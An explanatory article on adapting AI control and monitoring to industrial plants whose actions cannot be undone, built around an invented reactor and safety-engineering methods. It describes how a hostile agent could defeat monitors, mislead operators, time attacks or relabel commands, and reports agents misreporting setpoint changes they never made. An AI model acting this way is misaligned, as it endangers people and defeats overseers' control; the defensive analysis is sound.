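# Adapting AI control protocols to machinery whose actions cannot be undone

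## Background: AI that moves equipment, and four ways to oversee it

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were working against the people who run it. Operators assume the system might not mean well, instead of trying to prove that it does, and use checks, reviews and substitutes to keep the damage tolerable either way. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, traces the approach to work by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2023, in which one team designs the safeguards and another plays a deliberately subversive model. The methods were developed mostly for software, where a bad action is often a piece of code that somebody can delete.

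Mistakes with valves, pumps and robots are harder to undo. In an invented example, ordinary controls hold a chemical reactor at 60 °C. If the cooling fails, the contents warm at a constant 1.5 °C a minute until an independent trip shuts the process down at 90 °C, 20 minutes later. An AI agent, the system that proposes commands, is not assumed to be trustworthy. It sends the reactor 288 commands a day, an average of one every five minutes. Three of them each release a dose of catalyst, which no one can take back out of the vessel. Human experts have time to examine 12 commands a day.

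AI agents have begun to exceed their instructions, as their developers admit. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for such events. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises an operator's policies, controls or security measures, and their examples include the unauthorised use of physical actuators. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but mentions none in which an agent moved machinery.

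### The path of a command

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies, describes the Purdue Model, which engineers commonly use to sort industrial equipment into levels. Level 0 contains sensors, valves and motors. Level 1 contains local controllers. A typical one is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs a fixed program in a loop. Level 2 contains the supervisory software that operators use to watch and adjust a process. Site-wide planning and the office network are at higher levels.

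Suppose the AI agent is trying to cool the reactor by two degrees. It reads the current temperatures from the supervisory software and proposes a new setpoint, the target value that the controller works to hold, of 58 °C. The software treats this as a request to write one number to one address. If the request goes through, the controller starts comparing the measured temperature with 58 °C instead of 60 °C, and it opens the cooling valve further while the vessel is too warm. The contents cool, and the new readings go back to the agent. A command to add catalyst, by contrast, runs the dosing pump directly, and no controller adjusts the result afterwards.

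The natural place for a check is just before the write, and at least one real plant has one. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents built on large language models change setpoints on a test plant that dries air for industrial dry rooms. Every command goes through one piece of code, which checks, in order, whether the point is on the list allowed for the run, whether the value is in the permitted range, and whether a person has written to the plant recently. The code then applies limits on the size of each step, on the change per hour and in total, and on the waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the code writes the value, reads it back from the plant and records the command. It also records refusals.

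Reading the value back confirms that it arrived, but not that it was a good choice. Judging that takes some knowledge of what the plant will do next, which *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) puts into a separate validator. One version uses a model of the plant's structure to check whether a pump exists and whether the plant can reach the requested state from its present one. Another copies the current state into a digital twin (a simulation kept in step with the plant), applies the command there and checks the outcome. For changes that unfold slowly, the paper adds a comparison of the predicted and actual course while the change is under way. The language model has no authority to execute anything, and the ordinary controllers keep running underneath it.

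Oversight can therefore happen at roughly four points: the proposal, the write, the plant's response, and an independent protective device such as the reactor's trip, which acts on the temperature regardless of who requested what.

All of this assumes that the agent has only one route to the controller. At Joo and Kim's plant, operators can change setpoints through the supervisory software or a web page, and one of the four past incidents that Joo and Kim used as test cases was a sweep of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. A gate on the agent's route would not have stopped those changes. Lim, writing about banking software, likewise concludes that an organisation can stop a risky action beforehand only if it owns the gateway that the action must pass through.

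### Supervisory agents and robot policies

The agents described so far are supervisory. They change targets every few minutes, or after a fault, and leave the second-by-second work to conventional control. Vyas and colleagues allow such an agent tens of seconds per decision on slow processes, but advise against using one where the plant must react within milliseconds. One command every five minutes leaves time for a rule check, a simulation and sometimes a telephone call.

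Government agencies are more cautious about this arrangement than researchers are. CISA and its partners say language models typically run on business networks, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Meanwhile, *From Detection to Action* (2026) reviews research systems for tasks ranging from high-level planning to directly choosing actions. In one, a language model received sensor readings from a heating and ventilation system at each time step and responded with a thermostat or fan adjustment.

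A robot policy, by contrast, is a trained network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements many times a second. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes such policies from agents because a policy can produce competent movements without maintaining any long-term objective. For oversight, the number of commands matters at least as much as this distinction. A policy that sent ten commands a second would send 864,000 in a day, 3,000 times as many as the reactor's agent. Experts who can review 12 of those would see one in 72,000. They might also struggle to judge the ones they saw, because a tenth of a second of arm movement means very little outside the motion it belongs to.

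With robots, it therefore makes sense for a person to review the task ("move the flask to the centrifuge") before the motion starts, while automatic limits on speed, force and reach run at the policy's own pace. The two kinds of system may also become harder to distinguish. Zhu and Cai point to the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic published as a preview in August 2026. It proposes a common driver layer through which agents could discover and operate many different programmable devices.

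### The four methods in general terms

In trusted monitoring, a checker that the operators have reason to trust scores how suspicious each of the AI agent's outputs is. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes sending high-scoring outputs to a human for examination. In a related arrangement, a trusted substitute's output replaces each high-scoring one. In a plant, the trusted checker could be a table of limits, a simulation or a weaker AI model.

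Untrusted monitoring uses a capable AI model, often a separate copy of the agent, to check work that a trusted checker can't follow. Whatever is wrong with the agent may also be wrong with its copy, so Wibowo and Polyzos describe isolating the copy and withholding details of the problem to prevent the two from coordinating.

Resampling means asking the agent for a new proposal when the first looks suspicious. If the agent only rarely proposes something harmful, a second request will probably produce something else. Lim notes that the operator must be able to interrupt the agent between steps and query it again, and that the model's behaviour must stay the same from one query to the next.

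An audit budget is the number of commands that trusted experts can examine in a given time. For the reactor, the budget is 12 of 288 commands, or about 4 percent. A monitor's suspicion score usually determines which 12 they examine.

### What the methods take for granted

Each of these methods carries assumptions from software, and machinery breaks at least four of them.

A software team that finds a bad change can usually restore the earlier version. An imperfect monitor is therefore quite useful, because if it misses a bad change and somebody notices an hour later, the team loses only an hour. The reactor's setpoint is mostly reversible too, since an operator can change 58 °C back to 60 °C. But an operator cannot undo a catalyst dose, so the monitor has to catch a bad dose before it is added. Zhu and Cai list wear, faulty sensing and consequences that "cannot always be reset" among the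 difficulties that physical systems add, and they find that researchers have often tested verification and recovery only in settings that they could reset.

Waiting also does less harm in software than in a plant. When a monitor escalates a command or an operator asks for a new proposal, the equipment receives no command until the review ends. This only delays a code change, but a plant can move towards harm while it waits. If the reactor has lost its cooling and the held command would start a backup pump, ten minutes in an expert's queue use up 15 of the 30 degrees between the normal operating temperature and the trip. *OperAItor* (2026) tested AI-proposed actions on a simulated reactor and distillation process. In the four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, none of the single supervisory actions evaluated could keep the plant inside its projected safety envelope. Neither holding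 a command for review nor approving it was safe in those scenarios, which left only a sequence of actions or the protective equipment.

Audit budgets also assume that a late review still helps. According to Lim, a monitor that flags a dangerous action after execution is an audit mechanism and prevents nothing. In software, even a very late review can be useful. The TechRadar article reports that a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For the reactor, a review every evening comes too late to stop that day's three doses, but it may lead the operators to withdraw the agent before the fourth.

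Monitors are also harder to test on physical equipment. Measuring how often a monitor catches harmful actions requires showing it a great many of them, which is easy on a computer. The preregistered part of Joo and Kim's evaluation ran 1,304 trials on replayed plant records, compared with 14 live runs on the plant itself. All the live runs were attempts to do the job properly. Testing deliberately harmful commands live is harder still, because any command the monitor misses does the damage it was meant to prevent. The October guidance addresses a version of this problem. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the agencies as recommending that AI systems be used to attack an operator's controls only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, a condition that a working reactor would seldom meet.

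### Honest error and sabotage

An AI agent can send a bad command by mistake or because it is working against the operators. In examples of mistakes from Vyas and colleagues, the model invents a component name, ignores an actuator's limit, or requests a temperature that the cooling cannot reach. A sabotaging agent might send the same commands, but it can also choose the timing and type of command to exploit weaknesses in the check.

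This changes what a test result means. Suppose testers give the reactor's monitor 100 mistaken commands, including four catalyst doses. It stops 98, and the two it misses are both doses. If an agent's mistakes resemble the test set, the monitor will miss 2 percent of them. If an agent tries to do harm and exploits the gap by making every harmful command a catalyst dose, the same monitor will miss 50 percent.

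Judging by the studies above, experiments on physical equipment mostly test honest error. Joo and Kim measured how often their agents avoided the most plausible misreading of the plant's data, and found that supplying knowledge of the plant raised that rate by about 20 percentage points. They also measured whether the live runs brought the air into its target band, which 12 of the 14 did. Vyas and colleagues introduce equipment failures into the plant and test whether the agent can help it recover. *OperAItor* also concerns plant faults, and only in simulation. These studies provide good evidence about competence but hardly any about an agent that is trying to cause harm.

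A third possibility is that an outsider feeds the agent malicious instructions. The US agencies count the resulting actions as instructed and exclude them from their definition of a control incident, while Vyas and colleagues call the threat credible once a language model reads text from the plant. A range check that blocks a setpoint of 95 °C blocks it whether the agent is confused, hostile or hijacked. Fixed limits therefore carry over from error to sabotage far better than a measured catch rate does.

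## Sort commands by what can be undone and how soon harm follows

Operators need to know what each of an AI agent's commands could do before they can set sensible limits for the agent or make good use of 12 expert reviews a day. They can start by asking whether they could undo each command, which depends on the state of the plant as well as on the command.

Suppose a 1,000-litre tank gains 20 litres a minute while its feed valve is open. If someone opens the valve by mistake when the tank is half full, they have 25 minutes to close it before the tank overflows, and then they only need to drain the extra liquid. At 950 litres, they have two and a half minutes. The valve can be closed again in either case, but closing it does not recover liquid that has already spilled.

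Researchers in automated planning, who study how computers find sequences of actions, build this dependence into their definitions. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define reversibility relative to a set of states S. An action a is uniformly S-reversible if the same sequence of further actions, π, undoes it in every state s in S where a is possible. In their notation, π[a[s]] = s, where a[s] is the state that results from taking a in s. The claim that opening a valve is reversible is therefore incomplete without a condition such as "while the tank holds less than 900 litres". The answer also depends on what counts as the state. Closing the valve reverses opening it if engineers record only the valve's position, but not if they also record the tank's level.

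Robots also can't always undo an action by reversing their movements. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a vial's cap slips while a robot handles it, and moving the arm back to its earlier pose leaves the cap displaced and perhaps half unscrewed. According to *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a failed physical action can also change materials and use up supplies without leaving a complete record, so there may be no list of what to put back.

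Whether a command can be undone may depend on the machine's speed as much as its position. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes a region that pulls the robot inwards with more force than its motors can produce. A robot gets out only if it is moving fast enough to cross. A reactor has a comparable boundary, beyond which the reaction makes heat faster than full cooling can remove it, so opening the cooling valve no longer works.

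### Degrees of irreversibility

A command is irreversible if no later command available to the operators can undo its physical effect. Many commands are less final than that. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for the actions of software agents: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state at a limited, known cost. The earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, whoever is responsible can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

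The scale needs some adjustment for machinery. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes of physical state in the "hard to recover" class, which is too broad for a plant. Nearly every plant command changes a physical state, including a setpoint change that an operator could cancel in seconds.

The file experiments carry over better to machinery. When another person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased that person's work in every trial. Suppose the AI agent raises the reactor's setpoint from 60 °C to 61 °C, an operator answers an alarm by lowering it to 55 °C, and an automatic undo then writes back 60 °C, cancelling the operator's correction. An undo is itself a command, so it needs to be checked against the plant's current state.

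Undoing something also takes time and money. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) examines whether an agent can undo an action within a budget, and separates the cost if things go well from the cost the agent can guarantee. In the paper's example, a shopping agent places an order and then wants its full cart back. If the order has already shipped, the agent can return the item for 10 units, search again for 1 and put the item back in the cart for 1, a total of 12 if every step works. But the last step sometimes fails and sends the agent back to searching, so no budget is certain to be enough, even though the agent will eventually succeed.

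In a plant, the budget could be minutes. Suppose operators can reverse a command only by restarting a pump that sometimes fails to start, and each attempt takes two minutes. Two minutes is then the best case, not a guaranteed time. It is safer to record the guaranteed time, and to treat the command as irreversible if there is none or if it exceeds the time to harm. Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found a possible way to reverse 900, but a guaranteed way with a fixed maximum cost for only 383. Their method left 813 unclassified, and planning problems are not plants, so the proportions are weak evidence about machinery.

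Definitions of "irreversible" vary. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible when a compensating action exists but costs too much. For a plant, it is better to judge cost separately from reversibility, because an expensive remedy may still be worth using when people are in danger.

### Time to harm

Time to harm is the time between a bad command, or the lack of a good one, and damage or an emergency shutdown. Process engineers already use a similar measure. EEMUA's glossary entry *Process Safety Time*, based on the safety standard IEC 61508, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. *Revamps 2025 Issue*, from the refining magazine PTQ, divides that period into the time before the process reaches the trip point and the time left for the protective device to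 work.

For the reactor, the first of these parts is the 20 minutes between the loss of cooling and the trip. If cooling is lost at another temperature T, the trip comes after (90 − T) / 1.5 minutes. If the vessel could withstand 105 °C, the full process safety time would be 30 minutes. Monitoring of the AI agent should still fit within the first 20, because the other ten are reserved for the trip to work.

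The constant rate is a simplification. A real runaway reaction usually speeds up as it warms, so a projection from the current rate overestimates the time left.

The engineering definition also measures the time to harm from a failure, but an AI agent can start the sequence with a valid command to working equipment, at a time it chooses. Operators should therefore use the shortest time to harm from any state the agent could create or wait for. If they let the agent raise the setpoint as high as 75 °C, a later loss of cooling leaves 10 minutes before harm instead of 20.

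### The sorting procedure

These ideas lead to a procedure that a plant's engineers and operators can work through before they connect the agent:

1. List every command the AI agent can send, including those that nobody expects it to use.
2. For each command, write down what would restore the earlier condition, who could do it, at what cost and in what guaranteed time. Give separate answers for states of the plant where they differ.
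3. Estimate the time to harm twice, once for sending the command wrongly and once for failing to send it when the plant needs it.
4. Estimate the worst outcome.
5. Record whether the command can safely wait, in which states and for how long.

The fourth step requires deciding who might be nearby. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* distinguishes a hazardous event, which can cause harm, from a harmful event, which has done so. Whether a hazardous event becomes harmful depends on whether people are exposed and can escape. Engineers studying accidents can reasonably consider how often anyone stands beside the vessel. But an agent may choose to act when someone is there, so engineers should assume that someone is.

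### What hazard studies supply, and what they miss

Plants that handle dangerous materials usually have many of these answers on file. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or level were too high, too low or absent. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards, and these records supply much of the worst-outcome column and some of the remedies.

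System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) fits this task more directly because it starts from the commands. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake command is necessary on landing but dangerous during a normal takeoff. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives a simpler example, in which an operator opens a train's doors while the train is moving. The handbook lists four ways a controller can create a hazard: failing to give a needed command; giving a command that causes a hazard; giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order; and stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long.

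For the reactor, the first type would be failing to start the standby pump after a loss of cooling. The second would be dosing catalyst while the cooling is off. The third might be a late dose, after unreacted feed has collected in the vessel.

Neither method was designed for a hostile controller, and this weakens HAZOP more. *Integrate Cybersecurity into Process Hazard Analyses*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains that these analyses generally assume unintentional causes, such as human error or equipment failure. A team may reasonably dismiss a scenario in which the cooling pump stops and the temperature alarm fails in the same hour, because two unrelated faults rarely coincide, but an AI agent that can stop the pump and change the alarm limit can cause both within a minute.

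Security engineers have a partial remedy. *Cyber Related Process Hazard Analysis* recommends rereading the finished study for the worst consequences, and for any scenario where an attacker could reach both the initiating event and every barrier. For an AI agent, reviewers would check whether its own commands can reach them all. The reactor's independent trip should prevent this, provided that the agent cannot write to it. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, Marszal likewise argues for extending existing studies instead of starting again. He has a stake in this approach, having co-written a book on one such extension, but his argument seems right for AI agents too, because the physics in the study stays the same whatever caused the event.

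STPA needs less adaptation because it doesn't depend on a component breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard. Analysts can overlook that the agent may also create the context that makes a command dangerous. For example, "catalyst dosed while the cooling is off" looks like bad luck followed by a poor command, but the agent may have turned the cooling off first. For each dangerous context, the team should ask whether the agent's earlier commands could produce it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that analysts have only recently started applying STPA to frontier AI, so there is little experience to draw on.

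### Five commands for the reactor

The example reactor has main and standby cooling pumps, a feed line, a catalyst doser, and a valve at the bottom that dumps the whole batch into a tank of cold liquid, which stops the reaction. The AI agent can operate all of these, but not the trip at 90 °C. The table compares five of the agent's commands during normal operation and after a loss of cooling.

| Command | What restores the earlier condition | Worst result if the agent sends it wrongly in normal running | Result of withholding it after cooling is lost | Can it wait? |
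|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the setpoint by 1 °C | Writing back the old value | The vessel runs at 61 °C, still 29 °C below the trip | None | Yes |
| Start the standby pump | Stopping the pump | Wasted power | Trip after 20 minutes | Only while the main cooling works |
| Cut the feed | Reopening the feed, though lost production stays lost | A spoiled batch | Fresh material keeps arriving; trip after 20 minutes | Only while the main cooling works |
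| Dose catalyst | Nothing | The reaction outruns the cooling, possibly within minutes | None; withholding it is correct | Yes, up to a limit |
| Dump the batch | Nothing | Immediate loss of the whole batch | Trip after 20 minutes if the other remedies fail | Only while the main cooling works |

The catalyst dose and the dump are both irreversible, but after a loss of cooling it is right to hold the dose, whereas holding the dump uses up the time in which it could help. If an expert took 15 minutes to approve the dump, the vessel would be at 82.5 °C when the valve opened, five minutes from the trip. We therefore can't decide which commands need a person's approval by irreversibility alone. Letting the agent dump at will would also be unwise, because a hostile agent could destroy every batch.

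Some entries depend on further conditions. The dump is protective only if the tank below has room, and it is dangerous while the previous batch is still in the tank. A catalyst dose can be held only for a limited time. If the feed keeps running during the hold, unreacted material builds up, and a late dose may make it all react at once. The engineers have to decide how long the dose can wait and whether to stop the feed in the meantime. The setpoint change looks harmless partly because the table covers only single commands; thirty such changes would take the setpoint to the trip temperature.

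### Why the operators assign the class

An AI agent that intends harm has a reason to label a dangerous command as routine, but honest labels are unreliable too. Waghmare and Sufi examined the hints that software suppliers attach to tools for AI agents, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When they converted the hints into their five classes, the results differed from their own draft labels for 118 of 481 tools, including 33 where the result was lower. One of the two then rated tools with the help of AI suggestions and matched the draft on only 75 of 148 ratings. The draft may be wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy, but they suggest that reasonable people will disagree about a class unless someone writes down the assumptions behind it.

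The agent may know something useful, such as that a valve has begun to stick, so operators can let it raise a command's class but never lower it. If the agent marked all 285 of its ordinary daily commands as irreversible, reviewers could overlook the three catalyst doses, so its warnings should not displace the operators' own choices from the 12 reviews. Because a command's class depends on the state of the plant, the temperatures and levels that determine it must come from sensors whose readings the agent cannot alter.

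Recent frameworks mostly follow this division of labour. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on judging industrial advice from language models, requires a structured record for each proposed action. The record must include reversibility, fallback and recovery information, along with the evidence, the checks already made and the authority claimed. An evaluator then compares the record with a plant profile that people wrote, so a model's claim that an action is reversible is checked rather than accepted. The model cannot widen its authority by insisting that the situation demands it, and it cannot shorten the period over which the evaluator looks for consequences. So far the framework has profiles for a stirred reactor and a distillation column, both from the same project. Misra and colleagues say that it does not replace a HAZOP.

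In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) use a similar register for business work such as insurance claims. The register belongs to an engineer, not the agent, and marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. The class determines how strictly the software responds when it is in doubt about an action. It may let a reversible action proceed under observation but refer an irreversible one to a person. They tested this by replaying 42 cases that they wrote themselves, none of which involved machinery.

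*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends settling these classes before deployment and describing each undo by its consequences, because cancelling a command may leave its effects in place. It also adds a "pausable" class, which suits machinery particularly well. The reactor's operators can't take catalyst out of the vessel, but they could fit a doser that adds it evenly over ten minutes and stops on request. Anyone who noticed a bad dose after two minutes could then keep four-fifths of it out.

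## Set limits the AI agent cannot change

A doser that physically needs ten minutes to add its catalyst limits the AI agent, whatever the agent intends. Many older protections work the same way. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it, so the valve opens at the same pressure whether sabotage or a failed pump caused the rise. A narrow opening in a feed pipe caps the flow however far the agent opens the valve. On a robot, a steel stop keeps the arm out of a walkway, and a clutch that slips above a set force limits how hard the arm can push. A speed limit also helps, because an arm moving half as fast has a quarter of the kinetic energy. However, enforcing a speed limit usually requires a separate controller.

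Engineers can also reduce how much harm the agent could do. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) explains that process safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard or keep less dangerous material on site before they add devices to guard against it. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, finds very few equivalents in AI safety. For the example reactor, engineers could install a small pot that holds one dose of catalyst, which a worker refills by hand. However many dose commands the agent sent, it could add only one dose until the worker refilled the pot.

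### Safety functions and how often they fail

When a limit requires a measurement and a decision, plants use a safety function, which is an independent protective device that forces equipment to a defined state when the measurement crosses the limit. The reactor's trip at 90 °C is an example. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014) divides such a system into a sensor, a logic unit that makes the decision, and a final element such as a valve. It recommends a design that moves to a safe state if it loses power or air. It also recommends connecting the parts with dedicated wires instead of a shared network, which works well with an untrusted agent because the agent cannot write to a dedicated wire.

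Engineers rate a safety function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs). According to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a SIL 1 function fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The part of the standard on choosing a level, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), offers methods but does not set a level for any specific application, so nobody can look up the right level for a plant with an AI agent.

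Most of the failure probability comes from hidden faults. A valve can seize in the open position, and nobody will know until someone tests it or the plant needs it. If such faults occur at a rate λ and technicians test the device at intervals of T, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the resulting approximation:

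probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Suppose the reactor's trip develops 0.02 dangerous hidden faults a year and technicians test it annually. It fails 1 time in 100 when needed, which is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If they test it every three years, it fails 3 times in 100. An agent that schedules maintenance could therefore make the trip three times as likely to fail without sending it a command, so people should schedule these tests themselves.

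The same arithmetic shows which parts of a system most need work. The 61508 Association works through a pressure protection system with three sensors, two of which must agree, and two valves, either of which is enough. Its first estimate, which already allows for faults that disable several sensors at once, is that the system reduces risk by a factor of 777. Assuming that such faults are more common lowers the factor to 717, and allowing for tests that miss some faults lowers it to 295. The valves account for about four-fifths of the remaining failure probability and the computer for less than a thousandth. But the calculation covers only random hardware failures, not deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

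### The write path on a working plant

Relief valves and trips act only near the edge of disaster, so they permit a lot of bad operation. A software gate can set much tighter limits, and the dry-room plant run by Joo and Kim shows what such a gate does in practice. Every command from their agents goes through the same five stages:

1. The gate checks that the setpoint is on the list allowed for the run. In the live runs, that list had one entry.
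2. It checks that the value is in the permitted range, such as 15 to 21 °C for the supply air.
3. It checks whether a person has written to the plant recently, which prevents the agent from overriding an operator's correction.
4. A guard, which the plant also applies to other automated changes, limits the size of each step, the change per hour and in total, and the time between changes.
5. The gate writes the value and reads it back from the plant.

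In 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands through the gate, which refused 25 of them. Fifteen named a setpoint not on the list, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Nothing suggests sabotage. Eleven of the 15 commands for unlisted setpoints were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's notes, should be adjusted together with the supply air. Nobody sent the plant a command by hand during a run, so the third check had no human command to protect.

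In the temperature task, the agents were supposed to warm a chamber by 0.6 °C, but the guard's 3 °C limit on total setpoint change allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C. That was still inside the target band, but a tighter limit would have made the task impossible. Operators will face this trade-off between restricting the agent and letting it complete its task whenever they set such limits.

Reading the value back proved important because, in at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with read-back values. Joo and Kim conclude that the gate's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

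The agents also learned the limits from the refusals, because nobody had told them which setpoint they could change or how far. Operators should therefore assume that a hostile agent knows exactly where each limit is. They also need to make sure the agent cannot edit the gate's code, list or log, since software is much easier to alter than a spring.

### Multiplying the layers

Plants usually have several layers of protection, and layers of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will get past all of them. Analysts multiply how often something goes wrong by each layer's probability of failure. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511, under which a layer counts only if it targets the hazard in question, works independently of the other layers, is dependable, can be tested regularly, and reduces the risk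 at least tenfold. The draft gives typical failure probabilities of 1 in 10 for an operator responding to an alarm and 1 in 100 for a relief valve.

Suppose the reactor's agent sends 12 harmful commands a year. The gate misses 1 in 10 of them, the operator fails to respond to 1 in 10 of the resulting alarms, and the trip fails 1 time in 100.

| What the agent can defeat | Calculation | Accidents a year | Average time between accidents |
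|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0012 | About 830 years |
| The operator, by misleading them | 12 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.012 | About 83 years |
| The operator and the trip | 12 × 0.1 | 1.2 | 10 months |

The agents in the first and last rows both send 12 commands, but in the last row two of the layers no longer count.

The first row is valid only if the layers fail independently. If G, O and T stand for failures of the gate, the operator and the trip, the chance that all three fail is

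P(G) × P(O given G) × P(T given G and O)

The calculation in the first row uses the plain failure rates, 0.1 and 0.01, for the second and third terms. This is reasonable if the operator is no more likely to fail when the gate has failed. But an agent that gets a bad command past the gate may also have altered the temperature on the operator's screen, in which case the second term is close to 1.

Misleading the operator also moves the trip from low to high demand. The trip has to act 0.12 times a year when all layers work, but 1.2 times a year without the operator. A poster by the instrument supplier PR electronics puts the boundary between low and high demand at once a year. Engineers normally rate high-demand functions by failures per hour, so they would have to reassess the trip instead of reusing its 1 in 100 chance of failing on demand.

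The starting figure of 12 is unreliable too. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often cooling pumps fail, but a hostile agent chooses how often to attack. One harmful command a day would cause an accident about every 27 years, even if every layer worked as rated.

### Whether functional safety is enough

Engineers could reasonably argue that functional safety, the practice of reducing risk with devices such as the trip, already covers AI agents. Their main premise, which comes from Koelemij, is that how a process behaves depends on whether it is inside its safe limits, not on who pushed it out. Process safety also assumes that any operator, controller or sensor can be wrong. If a trip at 90 °C is the right response to a failed pump, it is also the right response to an agent that stops the pump on purpose.

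Existing practice is also stricter about independence than the simple multiplication suggests. In Frederickson's example, loss of cooling water and failure of a steam control loop can both cause a fire. When the control loop is the cause, the team does not count it as a protection, and the estimated accident rate rises tenfold. The US Department of Energy's *FAQs for DOE-STD-1195-2011* (2015) generally gives the ordinary control system no credit for important safety functions. It never counts that system as more than one layer of protection, so a gate inside the system could not count as a second.

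The rules for operators are equally demanding. Chambers, an engineer at the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that HSE gives no credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or who has other demands on their time. Many plants would fail that test, so for them the correct figure in the reactor calculation would have been 0.012 accidents a year even with a perfectly honest agent.

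The opposing argument is that these rules were written for accidents. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) shows that LOPA's arithmetic fails once deliberate attacks are possible. Plants usually give the control and safety systems separate sensors, computers and valves, but many keep a data link between the two. If an attack can cross that link, both systems can fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often that happens. The multiplication is valid only if the link is absent or fully secured. The paper considers outside attackers, but an AI agent that can write to the control system is already on one side of the link.

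Koelemij is closer to this second view. He considers traditional process safety essential, but because it mainly addresses accidental failures, he thinks it is not enough once digital systems can influence the process. He would give no AI authority over shutdown logic, trip settings or bypasses.

A failure rate of 1 in 100 is an average over the year, including any hours when technicians have switched the trip off for testing. A pump is no more likely to fail during those hours, but an agent might deliberately choose them to cause harm. Operators can deal with this easily by withdrawing the agent's write access whenever a safety function is out of service.

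The objection therefore invalidates the usual calculation, but many of the devices remain useful. The best response is to extend the rule from Frederickson's example by treating the agent as the cause of the accident and giving no credit to any layer that it can alter, mislead or wait out. Relief valves, mechanical stops and slipping clutches pass this test, as does a trip with its own sensor and no incoming data link. An operator passes only with a separate instrument, a separate way to act and enough time. Even then, Frederickson's draft puts the failure rate of a person under stress at 50 to 100 percent. The gate deserves little credit because its 1 in 10 figure is for typical mistakes, whereas a hostile agent would send commands that the gate lets through.

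Not counting the gate or the operator as protection raises the reactor's estimate to 12 × 0.01, or 0.12 accidents a year. If the danger is excess pressure, and the plant adds a relief valve that can handle it and fails 1 time in 100, the estimate returns to 0.0012, so two physical layers would provide as much protection as the original three were supposed to.

Britain's fuel industry made a similar change after the Buncefield depot exploded in 2005. According to Chambers, operators had been relied on both to control the filling of tanks and to catch errors. After the explosion, sites added an electromechanical device as a final layer of protection.

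### Harm inside the limits

Some harmful commands break no limit. The most serious for the reactor is an allowed catalyst dose at the wrong moment. The doser is on the list, the amount is normal, and no one has touched the plant recently, so the gate lets the command through. The trip may not help either, because it can stop the feed at 90 °C but cannot remove the catalyst, and the reaction may already be producing heat faster than the cooling can remove it. Under HSE's rules, as Chambers describes them, a layer counts only if it can prevent the unsafe state on its own, so even a fully working trip might earn no credit for this hazard.

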